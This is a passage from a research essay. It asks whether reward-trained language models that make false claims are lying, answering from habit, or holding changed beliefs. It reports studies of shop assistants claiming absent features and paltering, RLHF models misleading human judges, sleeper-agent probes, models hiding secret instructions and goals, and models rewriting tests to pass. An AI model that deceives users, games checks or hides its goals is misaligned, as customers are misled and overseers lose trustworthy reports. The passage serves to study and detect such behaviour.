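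These are averages over many conversations, so different mixtures of behavior could produce them. An assistant that ignored the table in 64% of conversations, and answered as before in the rest, would also claim about 68% of absent features. Most of its false claims would then be pure habit. Neither picture fully explains the results for unspecified features. The odds of a positive claim rose about 21-fold for those features and about 16-fold for absent ones, a difference Liang and colleagues found statistically significant. An explicit "absent" in the table apparently restrained the trained model a little, which would not happen if the model never read the table.

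Individual replies also count against an extreme form of reflex. One customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. The table listed the button for two models and left it unspecified for the third, the cheapest. Before training, the Llama-3-8b assistant reported this correctly. After training, it said that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest. But the same reply correctly described the cheapest model's convection feature and high wattage, and another model's sensor cooking, so the assistant was still using the table. The reflex, if there was one, affected only the feature that the customer had asked for.

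The trained assistants also did more *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. Liang and colleagues had a language model judge the replies, and its count of paltering in the marketplace rose by 57.8%, more than for any other technique they tracked. Paltering can be a learned pattern, such as praising the listed features and skipping the missing one, though it looks like the work of a model that knows what to leave out. The judge saw only the replies, so it could not tell which was happening. People who labelled a sample of replies from another test agreed on paltering only slightly more often than chance would predict.

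### An index of indifference

Cramér's V compares claims with the table, but indifference in Frankfurt's sense concerns what the speaker believes. Liang and colleagues therefore defined a Bullshit Index that compares each claim with the model's own belief. For the belief p, they ask the model whether the product has the feature and record the probability it puts on "yes". The claim y is 1 if the assistant told the customer that the feature was there and 0 if it denied it. The index is

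1 − |r|, with r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ · √(q(1 − q)).

Here r is the point-biserial correlation, the ordinary correlation when one of the two quantities takes only the values 0 and 1. The average belief is μ₁ for products the assistant said had the feature and μ₀ for the others, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of positive claims. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means they are nearly unrelated.

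Suppose the shop sells four phones, and the assistant believes they support 5G with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.316. If the assistant says "yes" for the first two phones and "no" for the others, μ₁ is 0.8, μ₀ is 0.2 and q is 0.5. The correlation is then 0.6/0.316 × 0.5, or 0.95, and the index is 0.05. The table gives the results for other sets of claims.

| Belief that the phone has 5G | Claims follow belief | One extra "yes" | Exact inversion | Always "yes" |
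|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.73 | −0.95 | Undefined |
| Index | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.05 | Undefined |

The exact inversion gets a low index because its claims depend on the beliefs as closely as honest claims do, only in reverse. Liang and colleagues use the sign of the correlation to tell the two apart and treat a value near −1 as lying. But a salesperson who lies to sell phones would say "yes" all four times, including for the phones that do have 5G. With no negative claims there is no μ₀, so the index is undefined for this seller. An assistant that says "yes" purely from habit, whatever it believes, would give the same four answers. The index is therefore undefined in the case where it would be most useful, and a few stray denials would produce a number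 without showing whether the speaker was lying or answering from habit.

A high index also doesn't require the answer to stop depending on the truth. In the toy assistant, suppose that half the phones have 5G and that the belief is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Raising w from 0 to 3 increases the index from 0.24 to 0.62 and cuts Cramér's V from 0.76 to 0.38, although the weight on t stays at 2. A general push toward "yes" changes both measures, so they can't show by themselves that the model's answers no longer depend on its beliefs.

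On the marketplace test scenarios, reward training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained model claimed features much more often, especially where its measured belief in them was low. Liang and colleagues read this as a loss of commitment to reporting the truth rather than confusion about what is true. The result counts against the view that beliefs and claims shifted together. It does less to separate habit from lying, since a model that was knowingly making false claims would also claim features it had little belief in.

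This calculation treats the model's answer to a second question as its belief, but reward training may have changed how the model answers that question too. The question also allows only "yes" or "no", while the classification of the claims includes "uncertain", so a model that has read "not specified" has no accurate answer to choose. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities of this kind may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

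The index is even less informative when beliefs hardly vary. In a separate test with 100 kinds of assistant, Liang and colleagues reported values of 0.952 for the commercial model GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, also a commercial model. They scored only scenarios that contained unfavourable facts, such as an investment fund with high risks, and asked whether the assistant believed and disclosed them. A model that believes nearly all of these facts has almost constant p, so the correlation between p and disclosure can be close to zero however the model decides what to disclose. The scores also do not match the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, which would give 0.52 and 0.87 under the formula. The test did not compare models before and after reward training, so it cannot show that reward caused the indifference.

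### A probe that found nothing

If the model has learned a habit of reporting, a search of its activations for the truth should fail. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an early failure of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks. For questions about long stories, a reward model scored the answers and the arguments for them. For programming, a solution earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests. People then judged the outputs under a time limit. Training barely improved correctness, but it made wrong answers more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the story questions, with a reward model built for that task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming.

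Wen and colleagues then tested whether a probe could detect the misleading outputs. They started from a published method for detecting flawed code from *sleeper agents*, models that researchers deliberately fine-tuned to write such code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The method takes the difference between a model's activations on two short texts, one in which an assistant confirms that it is a helpful AI and one in which it denies this. That difference gives a direction, and a new output's score is its position along it. On sleeper agents, the method had detected incorrect programs with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues replaced the direction with a small neural network, tried many layers and training settings, and kept the best result, but on their own feedback-trained model it was little better than guessing.

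They concluded that misleading behaviour that emerges from ordinary feedback can differ from behaviour that researchers plant on purpose. A sleeper agent may enter a distinct internal state when it sees its trigger, and a probe can detect that state. On the habit explanation, a model that has only learned to write convincing answers has no such state, because it produces its right and wrong answers in the same way.

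A probe may fail only because it is a poor probe. The comparison texts concern whether an assistant is helpful and contain nothing about code or stories, so the probe's direction may have picked up something that sleeper agents share with those texts but other misleading models do not. Choosing the best of many settings makes the failure more credible, but it doesn't help if the comparison texts pick out the wrong property. A small model may also not know that its program fails on an unusual input, in which case the output is an honest mistake and there is no hidden truth for a probe to find. Bottman and Oblomkov avoided both problems on Datalog by showing that their probe was 99% accurate on the model before reward training, so a failure afterwards would have been informative.

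Later work cast doubt on whether the models in the story task could have known the answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment for a blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to a few hundred. Using GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model received none of the story. In the reruns, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

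That looks like a plain reflex, but reward was not its only source. The published checkpoint from before reward training already answered B in 88.5% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, asked it to justify its answer first, and gave both it and the reward model the full story, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, where people rarely have time to read everything. Even so, on most of these questions the model lacked the information to know the right answer, so its false answers there can't show that it was indifferent to the truth.

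Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the probe, and they mainly studied the story task. The programming task's inputs were also truncated in about a third of cases, which probably left some models guessing there too. Wen and colleagues' probe result therefore gives only weak support to the habit explanation. A successful probe of a trained model is good evidence that the model still represents the truth, but a failed one could mean that the model never worked out the truth, that it never had the information, or that the researchers looked for the wrong signal.

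## The case that reward has changed what the model believes

Lying and habit both leave the model's beliefs as they were before training. The remaining explanation is that reward changed them. One hint of this is that the frozen Datalog probe's scores for most underivable goals crossed its cutoff to the derivable side. The general argument comes from psychology, where researchers have long suspected that people come to believe what suits them.

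### How people come to believe what suits them

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews experiments on people who wanted to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argues that such people search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and accept it only if they can build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. The search feels objective because they don't notice that they would have found different evidence if they had wanted a different conclusion, and might even have been able to justify the opposite one.

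In one of her own studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably started with the same beliefs about caffeine. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the risks as serious.

Saying something can also move a person's belief toward it. Kunda describes an experiment in which people endorsed a law limiting free speech and afterwards opposed it less than a comparison group did, though they still opposed it. She takes such limits as a sign that existing beliefs constrain how far a wish can change what a person believes.

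von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, propose a reason why evolution might have favoured such a tendency. A person who knowingly lies may give signs of it, and a person who believes the false claim has no such signs to give. Believing it also saves the mental effort of lying, and it can reduce the punishment if others discover the falsehood. Applied to the shop, the argument would be that a grader penalises lies it can detect, so reward training favours an assistant that believes what it tells customers.

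### Which premises hold for a model

One well-supported premise is that reward, like natural selection, can favour a false claim that works, because reward acts on what a model outputs and selection acts on what an animal does.

The premise about signs of lying is only partly true. A grader who reads text cannot hear a hesitant voice. The model can still give itself away by admitting the lie in reasoning that the grader reads, but training can remove that admission without changing what the model believes. Reward would put more pressure on belief if it included a lie detector that reads the model's activations, because the model's internal state would then directly affect its score. None of the reward-trained models described so far was trained with such a detector.

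The other two advantages apply poorly to language models. A model does the same amount of computation for each word whether the word is true or false, so lying takes no extra computation in that sense, although a small model may have little spare capacity. If the grader scores only the answer, believing a false claim also doesn't reduce the penalty for making it.

Self-deception is puzzling even in people. If a person deceives themselves in the way they might deceive someone else, they must believe a claim and its opposite at once, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* calls the static paradox. Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, raises the same objection to von Hippel and Trivers, and calls selective handling of information "self-bias". Von Hippel and Trivers answer the paradox by dividing the mind, so that, for instance, unconscious memory can keep what conscious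 memory has lost.

Training can distort a model's belief without paradox, because it changes the belief from outside and the model never has to know the truth. Self-deception, by contrast, requires two representations, as Pinker (2011) argues in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*. One is accurate and the other systematically inaccurate, and the part that has the accurate one controls what the other part receives. A probe might therefore find the truth in a self-deceived model as easily as in a lying one.

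Pinker accepts that self-deception can help when there is an audience to fool, but he argues that without one, evolution should leave the information accurate and change the rule for acting on it. His example is someone who checks a thermometer each morning and always dresses too warmly. They could alter the thermometer to show 70 degrees when it is 65, or put on a sweater at 60 degrees instead of 65. Either change would stop the overdressing, but the altered thermometer will also show 35 degrees when it is 30, and the person will leave their potted plants outside to freeze.

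This is the same argument as the one about the assistant that must also pack the right SIM card, but Pinker adds that it applies only if more than one rule uses the information. If only one rule does, he says, the information needs no separate representation and can merge with the rule into a reflex. An assistant should therefore keep the truth if it has other uses for it and develop a habit if it doesn't, and neither case favours a changed belief.

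His argument concerns the best design, which reward training doesn't necessarily find. Each update adjusts many parameters at once in whatever direction raises the score, and damaging the model's knowledge of a fact doesn't lower the score if no task in that training run depends on that fact. Reward training could therefore change a belief as a side effect.

Kunda's account has a different gap, because it requires a wish about the outcome. She deliberately leaves open how people represent such wishes, but the shop's assistant gets no reward when it talks to a real customer, so it may have nothing that corresponds to a wish. If reason limits belief, as she proposes, false claims should grow most where the evidence is weakest. In Liang and colleagues' marketplace, claims did rise slightly more for features that the table left unspecified than for those it listed as absent. The collapsed Datalog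 models fit this prediction badly, since they also gave false verdicts on goals that they had almost always judged correctly before training.

### How an algorithm can produce overconfidence

Training can also make a model's claims too confident when neither a motive nor an audience is involved. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of events whose outcomes are partly random. The model answers with a probability q, and the training data contain only what happened, a = 1 if the event occurred and a = 0 if it didn't. The reward is

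r(q, a) = a · log q + (1 − a) · log(1 − q).

If events of this kind occur with probability p, the average reward for giving them probability q is p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q). This is highest when q equals p, so the reward favours an accurate probability.

Their first test used simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. In place of a language model, it used a table that held, for each category, the chance of giving each answer from 0.01 to 0.99. GRPO drove the answers to 0.99 for categories with a true probability above one half and to 0.01 for those below it. PPO gave accurate probabilities, and so did RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the other answers in its group.

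The second test used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and real results from gene experiments. The model had to estimate the chance that reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events occurred, and the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranked events that occurred above events that didn't.

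| Training method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, simulated | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without its division step | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Bereket and Leskovec identify the division step as the cause. After subtracting the group's average from each score, standard GRPO divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how widely they spread. This changes which answers training favours, because the spread depends on what happened.

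Suppose the shop's assistant estimates the chance that a parcel will arrive the next day, and 70% of such parcels do. One group contains the answers 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If the parcel arrives, the three scores are close together (−0.51, −0.36 and −0.22), with a standard deviation of 0.12. If it is late, they are further apart (−0.92, −1.20 and −1.61), with a standard deviation of 0.28. The table shows the push each answer receives before the division, then the average push over many parcels with and without the division.

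| Answer | Push if the parcel arrives | Push if it is late | Average push without division | Average push with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.147 | +0.327 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | +0.007 | +0.039 | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | +0.140 | −0.366 | −0.012 | +0.45 |

The division moves the strongest push from the true value, 0.7, to 0.8. The penalty for saying 0.8 about a late parcel is large, but the algorithm divides it by 0.28, while it divides the gain on a parcel that arrives on time by only 0.12.

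Bereket and Leskovec give the general form. The average push on an answer q is approximately

p · (r(q, 1) − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p) · (r(q, 0) − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and the standard deviation of the scores when the event occurs, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same when it doesn't, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In their simulations with p at 0.7, the push was nearly correct while the answers were spread evenly over the whole range. Once the answers gathered around 0.7, the push favoured higher ones. As the answers rose, σ₀ grew relative to σ₁, which weakened the penalty for overconfidence further and pushed the answers higher still.

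The formula assumes a large group. The simulations used groups of 1,000, but the gene experiment used groups of four, so the formula is only a rough guide there. The stronger evidence is that removing the division removed nearly all of the error in both tests.

The grader did not cause this overconfidence. In the gene experiment, the GRPO model's average reward on held-out questions began to fall early in training, so its answers were shifting toward ones that earned less. This overconfidence differs from the kind von Hippel and Trivers describe, which brings social advantages, and is closer to what Pinker calls an error or a bias, with no deceiver involved.

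### Whether a stated probability is a belief

If an assistant used to put a parcel's chance at 70% and now puts it at 99%, it is natural to say that it has become surer. The GRPO results offer some support, since the simulated model lost information as well as accuracy. It gave the same 0.99 to events with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, which is why its AUROC fell. That model is only a table of answers, so it has no more accurate estimate that it could be misreporting.

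The same simplicity counts against treating the result as evidence about belief in a language model. The table has no knowledge of the events beyond its habits of answering, yet it developed the same fault as Qwen3-4B, so the mechanism works on anything that outputs a number. Qwen3-4B might still represent the right probability and have learned to report a number near 1 whenever it leans toward "yes". Its accuracy fits this, because when Bereket and Leskovec counted each estimate only as above or below one half, the model trained with GRPO was right 67% of the time, and those trained with other methods were right 67% to 68% of the time. They didn't examine the model's activations. They caution that even a well-calibrated answer need not reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty.

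Kunda discusses a similar difficulty in people. Most of the studies she reviews found that people expect events they want, such as drawing a winning card, more than events they don't. In one experiment, however, groups differed when they predicted on a six-point scale whether they would have to take a test, but gave the same percentage estimates for people in their own condition. Kunda suggests that a wish may sometimes change how people interpret a probability without changing the number they give. A model could show the reverse, giving a different number but making the same decisions.

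A bet would distinguish the two. Suppose the shop can insure a parcel for £5 and receives £20 if it is late. If the chance of delay is 30%, the insurance pays out £6 on average, so the assistant should buy it. If the chance is 1%, it pays out only 20p on average, so the assistant should not. An assistant that says the parcel is 99% likely to arrive on time but buys the insurance is acting on a different probability from the one it reports. If it refuses, its overconfidence has spread beyond the answer that training shaped, and a changed belief becomes more plausible. The tester would have to ask for the purchase decision before the probability, since the assistant might otherwise base the decision on the number it had stated.

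### Reasons for a rewarded choice

A written argument might reveal more about a model's beliefs than a number does. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B, an open model, to recommend opposite choices. They trained one copy to recommend a reward now over a larger reward later, and another to recommend the reverse. They trained a third to recommend a safe option with a middling result over a risky one that might turn out better or worse, and a fourth to recommend the reverse.

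Training ran for ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 16 responses to every question, giving its reasoning before its answer. A response scored 1 if it recommended the option that Howe and Carroll had chosen to reward and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for the wrong format. They then trained the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses using KTO, a method that learns from examples labelled good or bad. These examples included the reasoning, although its quality did not affect the score.

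They then tested each copy on new questions with a "constitution", a list of principles that asked for the opposite of what the copy had learned. A copy trained to recommend the immediate reward, for example, was told to favour long-term benefit. As training went on, the copies followed these principles less often and more often argued that their choices satisfied them. One copy justified choosing the immediate option by reinterpreting a principle about helpfulness and playing down one about creating value, because "I may not even need it in a year".

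Howe and Carroll asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to score the reasoning from 1, fully genuine, to 5, fully motivated. The scores rose over training on both kinds of choice and in both directions. To check Gemini's scores, one of the two researchers rated 50 responses from the eighth round of the test in which a model that had learned to prefer "now" was told to prefer "later". The two sets of scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. They differed by two points in three cases and by four points in one.

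This is stronger evidence than a collection of bad arguments would be, because the two copies were trained in opposite directions. Both began as the same model and trained on the same questions, so a difference in their original views cannot explain why one came to defend caution and the other risk. Kunda often could not rule out that explanation in studies of people. For example, smokers found a report on the dangers of smoking less convincing than non-smokers did, but they may have thought smoking was safer before they read it. Kunda also claimed that the same person might justify opposite conclusions on different occasions, much as these two copies of one model did.

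It is less clear what the copies came to believe. Training rewarded a recommendation, and whether to take a smaller sum today can be a matter of preference. The claim that a principle requiring long-term benefit supports the immediate option is more clearly false. The copies would make that claim if their belief about what the principle means had changed, but also if they had a habit of recommending "now" and a general ability to defend whatever they had already written.

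The test prompt makes the second explanation more plausible. It asks the model which answer it believes is correct before the model works through the principles, so the arguments come after the choice. Howe and Carroll acknowledge the worry that this produces justification after the fact, but reply that the model writes everything in one response and already has the principles in front of it when it gives its first answer. That shows the model could have taken the principles into account, but it doesn't show that its arguments led it to the choice. Howe and Carroll also tested a prompt that told the model to follow the principles. The model followed them more often on average, but in most settings compliance still declined with training, and motivated reasoning usually increased, though less smoothly.

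They do not claim that the model believes its arguments. They describe motivated reasoning as whether the model "thinks what it wants to think", which they separate from whether its written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. In their account, a model could sincerely believe a distorted argument, or write a careful one that has little to do with how it chose its answer. The judge scored the text, so its ratings don't show which of these happened. They also tested only one model, ran each experiment once, and used only about 60 test questions per setting.

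### Observations that would show a changed belief

A simple control would test whether habit explains these arguments. A researcher could start the original model's response with the trained model's opening recommendation, as if the original model had written it, and let the original model continue through the principles. If its arguments were equally strained, a changed belief would not be needed to explain the trained model's arguments. If it corrected the recommendation or defended it less well, training must have changed more than the first answer.

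The trained model could also judge another assistant's arguments, so that it has no recommendation of its own to defend. If training changed its view of the principles, it should accept a weak case for the immediate option and reject an equally weak case for the later one, whereas if it learned only a habit of recommending "now", it should find the same faults in both. The questions would have to look unlike those in training, because otherwise the habit might also produce the verdict.

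A changed belief should also affect other beliefs that depend on it. Kunda describes an experiment in which persuading people that certain events were likely also made the events seem more desirable to them. The effect spread to logically related beliefs that the researchers had never mentioned. If the shop's assistant really believes the phone has 5G, it should recommend a 5G contract and expect the phone to download films at 5G speeds, even if training never rewarded either answer. Researchers who deliberately implant false beliefs in models test for this kind of spread.

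Another test is to give the assistant strong evidence. On Kunda's account, people give up a belief that suits them when they can no longer justify it. Similarly, an assistant that misreads an ambiguous data sheet in the phone's favour should correct itself when the sheet states plainly that the phone cannot use 5G networks. If it keeps saying "yes" to the customer but reports the limit correctly to an engineer, it still has the correct information. Probes that try to detect rationalization in the activations could add evidence about what happens before the model writes its reasons, but a changed probe reading would still need support from the model's behaviour.

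## What it would take to show that a model believes its claim

Testers can use a model's behaviour as evidence for or against a changed belief only if they agree on what believing would look like in a language model. A common way to test what a person believes is to offer a bet, and the parcel insurance test uses the same method. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this method fails for a model, which cannot receive the money and might not want it. Buying the insurance is therefore evidence about belief only if the assistant is trying to save the shop money.

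Asking the model whether it believes its claim does not solve the problem either. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that models sometimes hallucinate or lie, so we can't simply trust what they report about their own beliefs. It adds that a model asked what it believes probably doesn't inspect its internal state before answering.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning some way the network marks a sentence as true or false and then uses that mark to choose its words. They propose four standards for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

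*Accuracy* means that readings of the representation are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, such as whether penguins can fly. Herrmann and Levinstein treat accuracy as a starting point, so it need not exclude distorted beliefs, which are false by definition. They expect that a method that reads true beliefs reliably could then be used to look for systematically false ones. In the shop, a tester would check the method on features that reward training left alone, such as screen size, before applying it to 5G.

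Accuracy is not enough to show that a method detects belief, because other properties often go along with truth. The method might instead detect whether a claim is easy to verify online. In earlier work, the same two researchers tested a published probe whose training sentences contained no negations. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

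*Coherence* means that the readings fit together. If the assistant believes that the phone supports 5G, it should disbelieve that the phone lacks 5G, and rephrasing the sentence should not change the reading. A tester can check this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but an assistant that believes it is even should disbelieve that it is odd. However, coherent readings might not track what the assistant itself believes. They might instead track what most Westerners believe, which is Herrmann and Levinstein's example, or, in the shop, what a salesperson would say about the phone.

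*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects, so a method that works for phones should also work for televisions and parcels. Without uniformity, a tester could not read the model's belief on a question whose answer nobody had checked.

*Use* means that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If a tester shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was using that representation. A dishonest model can also meet this standard, because true beliefs are useful for deception. An assistant that represents "no 5G" and relies on it to pack the 4G SIM card meets the standard for packing, whatever it tells customers. Meeting it there would not settle whether the assistant's false claim is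 a lie or a habit.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied these standards to several models. The large ones distinguished true from false well, and changing their activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and probes trained on diverse data found a direction that held across subjects. These results make it reasonable to speak of belief in such models, but they don't show what reward training does to a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable while training changes a model's weights, so their standards allow for a belief that reward has altered.

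### Quicker criteria, and the cases they leave out

Researchers who label thousands of statements as lies need a faster test. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three criteria: the model's answer to the neutral question, the evidence in the input, or a belief that training instilled. The table applies all three to the shop's assistant.

| Criterion | What a tester must show | Result for the 4G phone |
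|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the context | The model's input clearly states the fact | The assistant believes "4G", because the data sheet lists it |
| Answer without pressure | The model gives the true answer after the smallest change that removes the pressure | It believes "4G" if it tells an engineer so |
| Belief instilled by training | The model does well on training data that it could not master without the fact | It believes "4G" if the phone is famous enough for earlier training to have taught this |

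The third criterion cannot show that reward instilled the belief in 5G, because the assistant could earn the full reward without it.

The first criterion makes the false claim a knowing falsehood by definition, even if the assistant also acts as though it believed the claim, by packing a 5G SIM card and recommending a 5G contract. Cooney and colleagues accept that models usually take in facts from their input, but are less sure that they do when a fact seems implausible to them. A rewarded assistant might find "4G only" implausible for a new phone.

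Testing without pressure has a different limit, because changing the prompt can't undo the effects of reward during training. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, testers first asked a model a question neutrally and then added pressure to the prompt, such as a role to play or a threat. A tester can remove that kind of pressure. In the shop, a tester can remove the eager customer but not the effects of the reward. If the assistant also tells the engineer "5G", the cause could be a changed belief or a habit that extends to engineers.

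*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a stricter version, the *default belief*, which is the position a model consistently takes as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The experiment samples five answers to each question and discards questions where the answers disagree with the facts. This suits a study of models that contradict their own knowledge while playing a role, but it would not suit the shop, where reward training shaped the ordinary assistant itself. If all five answers were "yes, 5G", the false claim would be the default belief and the experiment would drop the question, so a dataset built this way cannot contain a distorted belief.

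Researchers also disagree about when the model must hold the belief. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows, in that context, that it is false. Wang and colleagues also count statements that the model would recognise as false in most other contexts, even if it was confused at the time. An assistant that says "yes" by reflex, without consulting the sheet, but answers engineers correctly is therefore lying under the second definition but not the first.

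### How far a false belief reaches

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out tests for beliefs that researchers have deliberately implanted in a model. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Their measure, *belief depth*, covers how far the model applies a fact in related tasks, how well the fact holds up when challenged, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

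They tested whether a fact carries over by using tasks that depend on it without mentioning it. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response matched the false fact or the true one.

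To test whether the model held to a false fact when challenged, they told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The table summarises the results for three ways of implanting the facts.

| Method | Carries into related tasks | Survives challenge |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt written to be as convincing as possible | Yes, except for the most implausible facts | Often not |
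| Direct edits to the model's weights | Mostly not | No |
| Fine-tuning on documents that assume the fact | Yes, with the same exception in practical tasks | Yes, except for some of the most implausible facts |

A tester has to challenge the claim as well as check that it carries over to other tasks. The prompted models used the false fact in code and estimates, but often abandoned it when another model argued against it. An assistant that consistently plays a salesperson could pass the same tests by writing 5G into the product page and the delivery note. Passing one challenge is not enough either, because the model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

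Slocum and colleagues used document training to teach six false facts to Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers. Up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning hardly changed how often it relied on them. In one case it mentioned that 350°F is the common advice and still chose 450°F. So a model that considers the truth in its written reasoning and rejects it may still sincerely believe the false claim.

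The researchers implanted these facts by training on documents, not by reward. The successful method used 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact, including articles and textbook passages, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The documents were based on a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, with background and supporting reasons. Less varied training, on paraphrases of that description, produced beliefs that carried over less well. A reward for saying "yes, this phone supports 5G" supplies no such background. If the same pattern holds under reward, most claims learned that way should be shallow, but Slocum and colleagues did not test this.

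The shop also differs because the assistant rereads the fact on a data sheet each time. A distorted belief would probably concern more than one phone, for example that a sheet listing 4G often leaves out faster networks. A researcher could test for this by asking the assistant to write a program that sorts phones by network from their sheets, or to check another shop's catalogue for errors. The researcher could then quote the 4G entry and ask how the phone could use 5G. If the assistant explains the entry away for engineers and in its own program as well as for customers, it has a belief about data sheets, but if it does so only for customers, it has something closer to a sales habit or a lie.

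### Removing the reason to lie

Recovery tests try to restore the truth rather than test the false claim. Someone who lies for a reward may stop when the reward no longer depends on the lie, while someone who sincerely believes the claim should keep repeating it.

Wang and colleagues tried this in five settings. In two, a prompt pushed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 toward false answers. In the others, researchers had trained a model to hide something. One model followed instructions written in a simple cipher and denied they existed. Another pursued a goal of exploiting flaws in reward models and hid it. Cooney and colleagues list that model as trained partly by reinforcement learning. Researchers caused these falsehoods deliberately, so they are not side effects of a careless grader.

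The best single intervention was *honesty fine-tuning*, which trains a model on examples of confession unrelated to the tests. In one example, a car adviser has instructions to play down dangerous faults and admits this when the user asks whether it has deceptive instructions. Honesty fine-tuning raised the average rate of honest responses across the five settings from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Three settings reached about 80% or more with the combination, but on the secret goal, fine-tuning reached only 36% and prompting 10%.

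Wang and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the models already had the knowledge, since the fine-tuning examples contained no answers to the test questions. The argument is strongest when the recovered answer is specific. The model with the secret cipher decoded its hidden instruction as "treat each moment like high drama". The model with the secret goal named several of its trained quirks, including recommending chocolate in recipes. Neither model could have learned its answer from confessions about car brakes.

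In one challenge, Slocum and colleagues told models to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Models that had learned a false fact from documents hardly changed their answers, while models given it in a prompt abandoned it much more often. A deep false belief can therefore survive an appeal for honesty, as the test requires.

A tester can also ask the model about something it has just done. Some programming tasks have tests that contradict one another, so no correct program can pass them all. A model that passes must have cheated, and the tester can ask whether it did. A model that rewrote a faulty test may think of that as a repair, so "Did you change the tests?" leaves less room for disagreement than "Did you cheat?" In the shop, the tester could ask what the assistant told the customer and then which networks the sheet lists. If it answers both correctly,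 it can see the contradiction afterwards, but it may not have noticed it during the sale.

### A new answer or an old one

An honesty intervention might also teach the model a new answer. The fully indifferent assistant from the toy model says "yes" for 95% of phones of either kind. The table compares two results of giving it honesty training. In one, training restores a truth signal with a weight of 2 and removes the push toward "yes". In the other, training leaves the weight at 0 and reverses the push, so the assistant tends to say "no" for both kinds of phone.

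| Assistant | Says "no" about 4G phones | Says "no" about 5G phones |
|---|---|---|
| Before honesty training | 5% | 5% |
| Truth signal restored | 88% | 12% |
| New habit of denial | 95% | 95% |

A tester who asks only about 4G phones would think the habit of denial was the better recovery. Asking about 5G phones as well exposes the habit. It is also useful to ask about phones whose sheet doesn't specify the network, because an honest assistant should say that it doesn't know.

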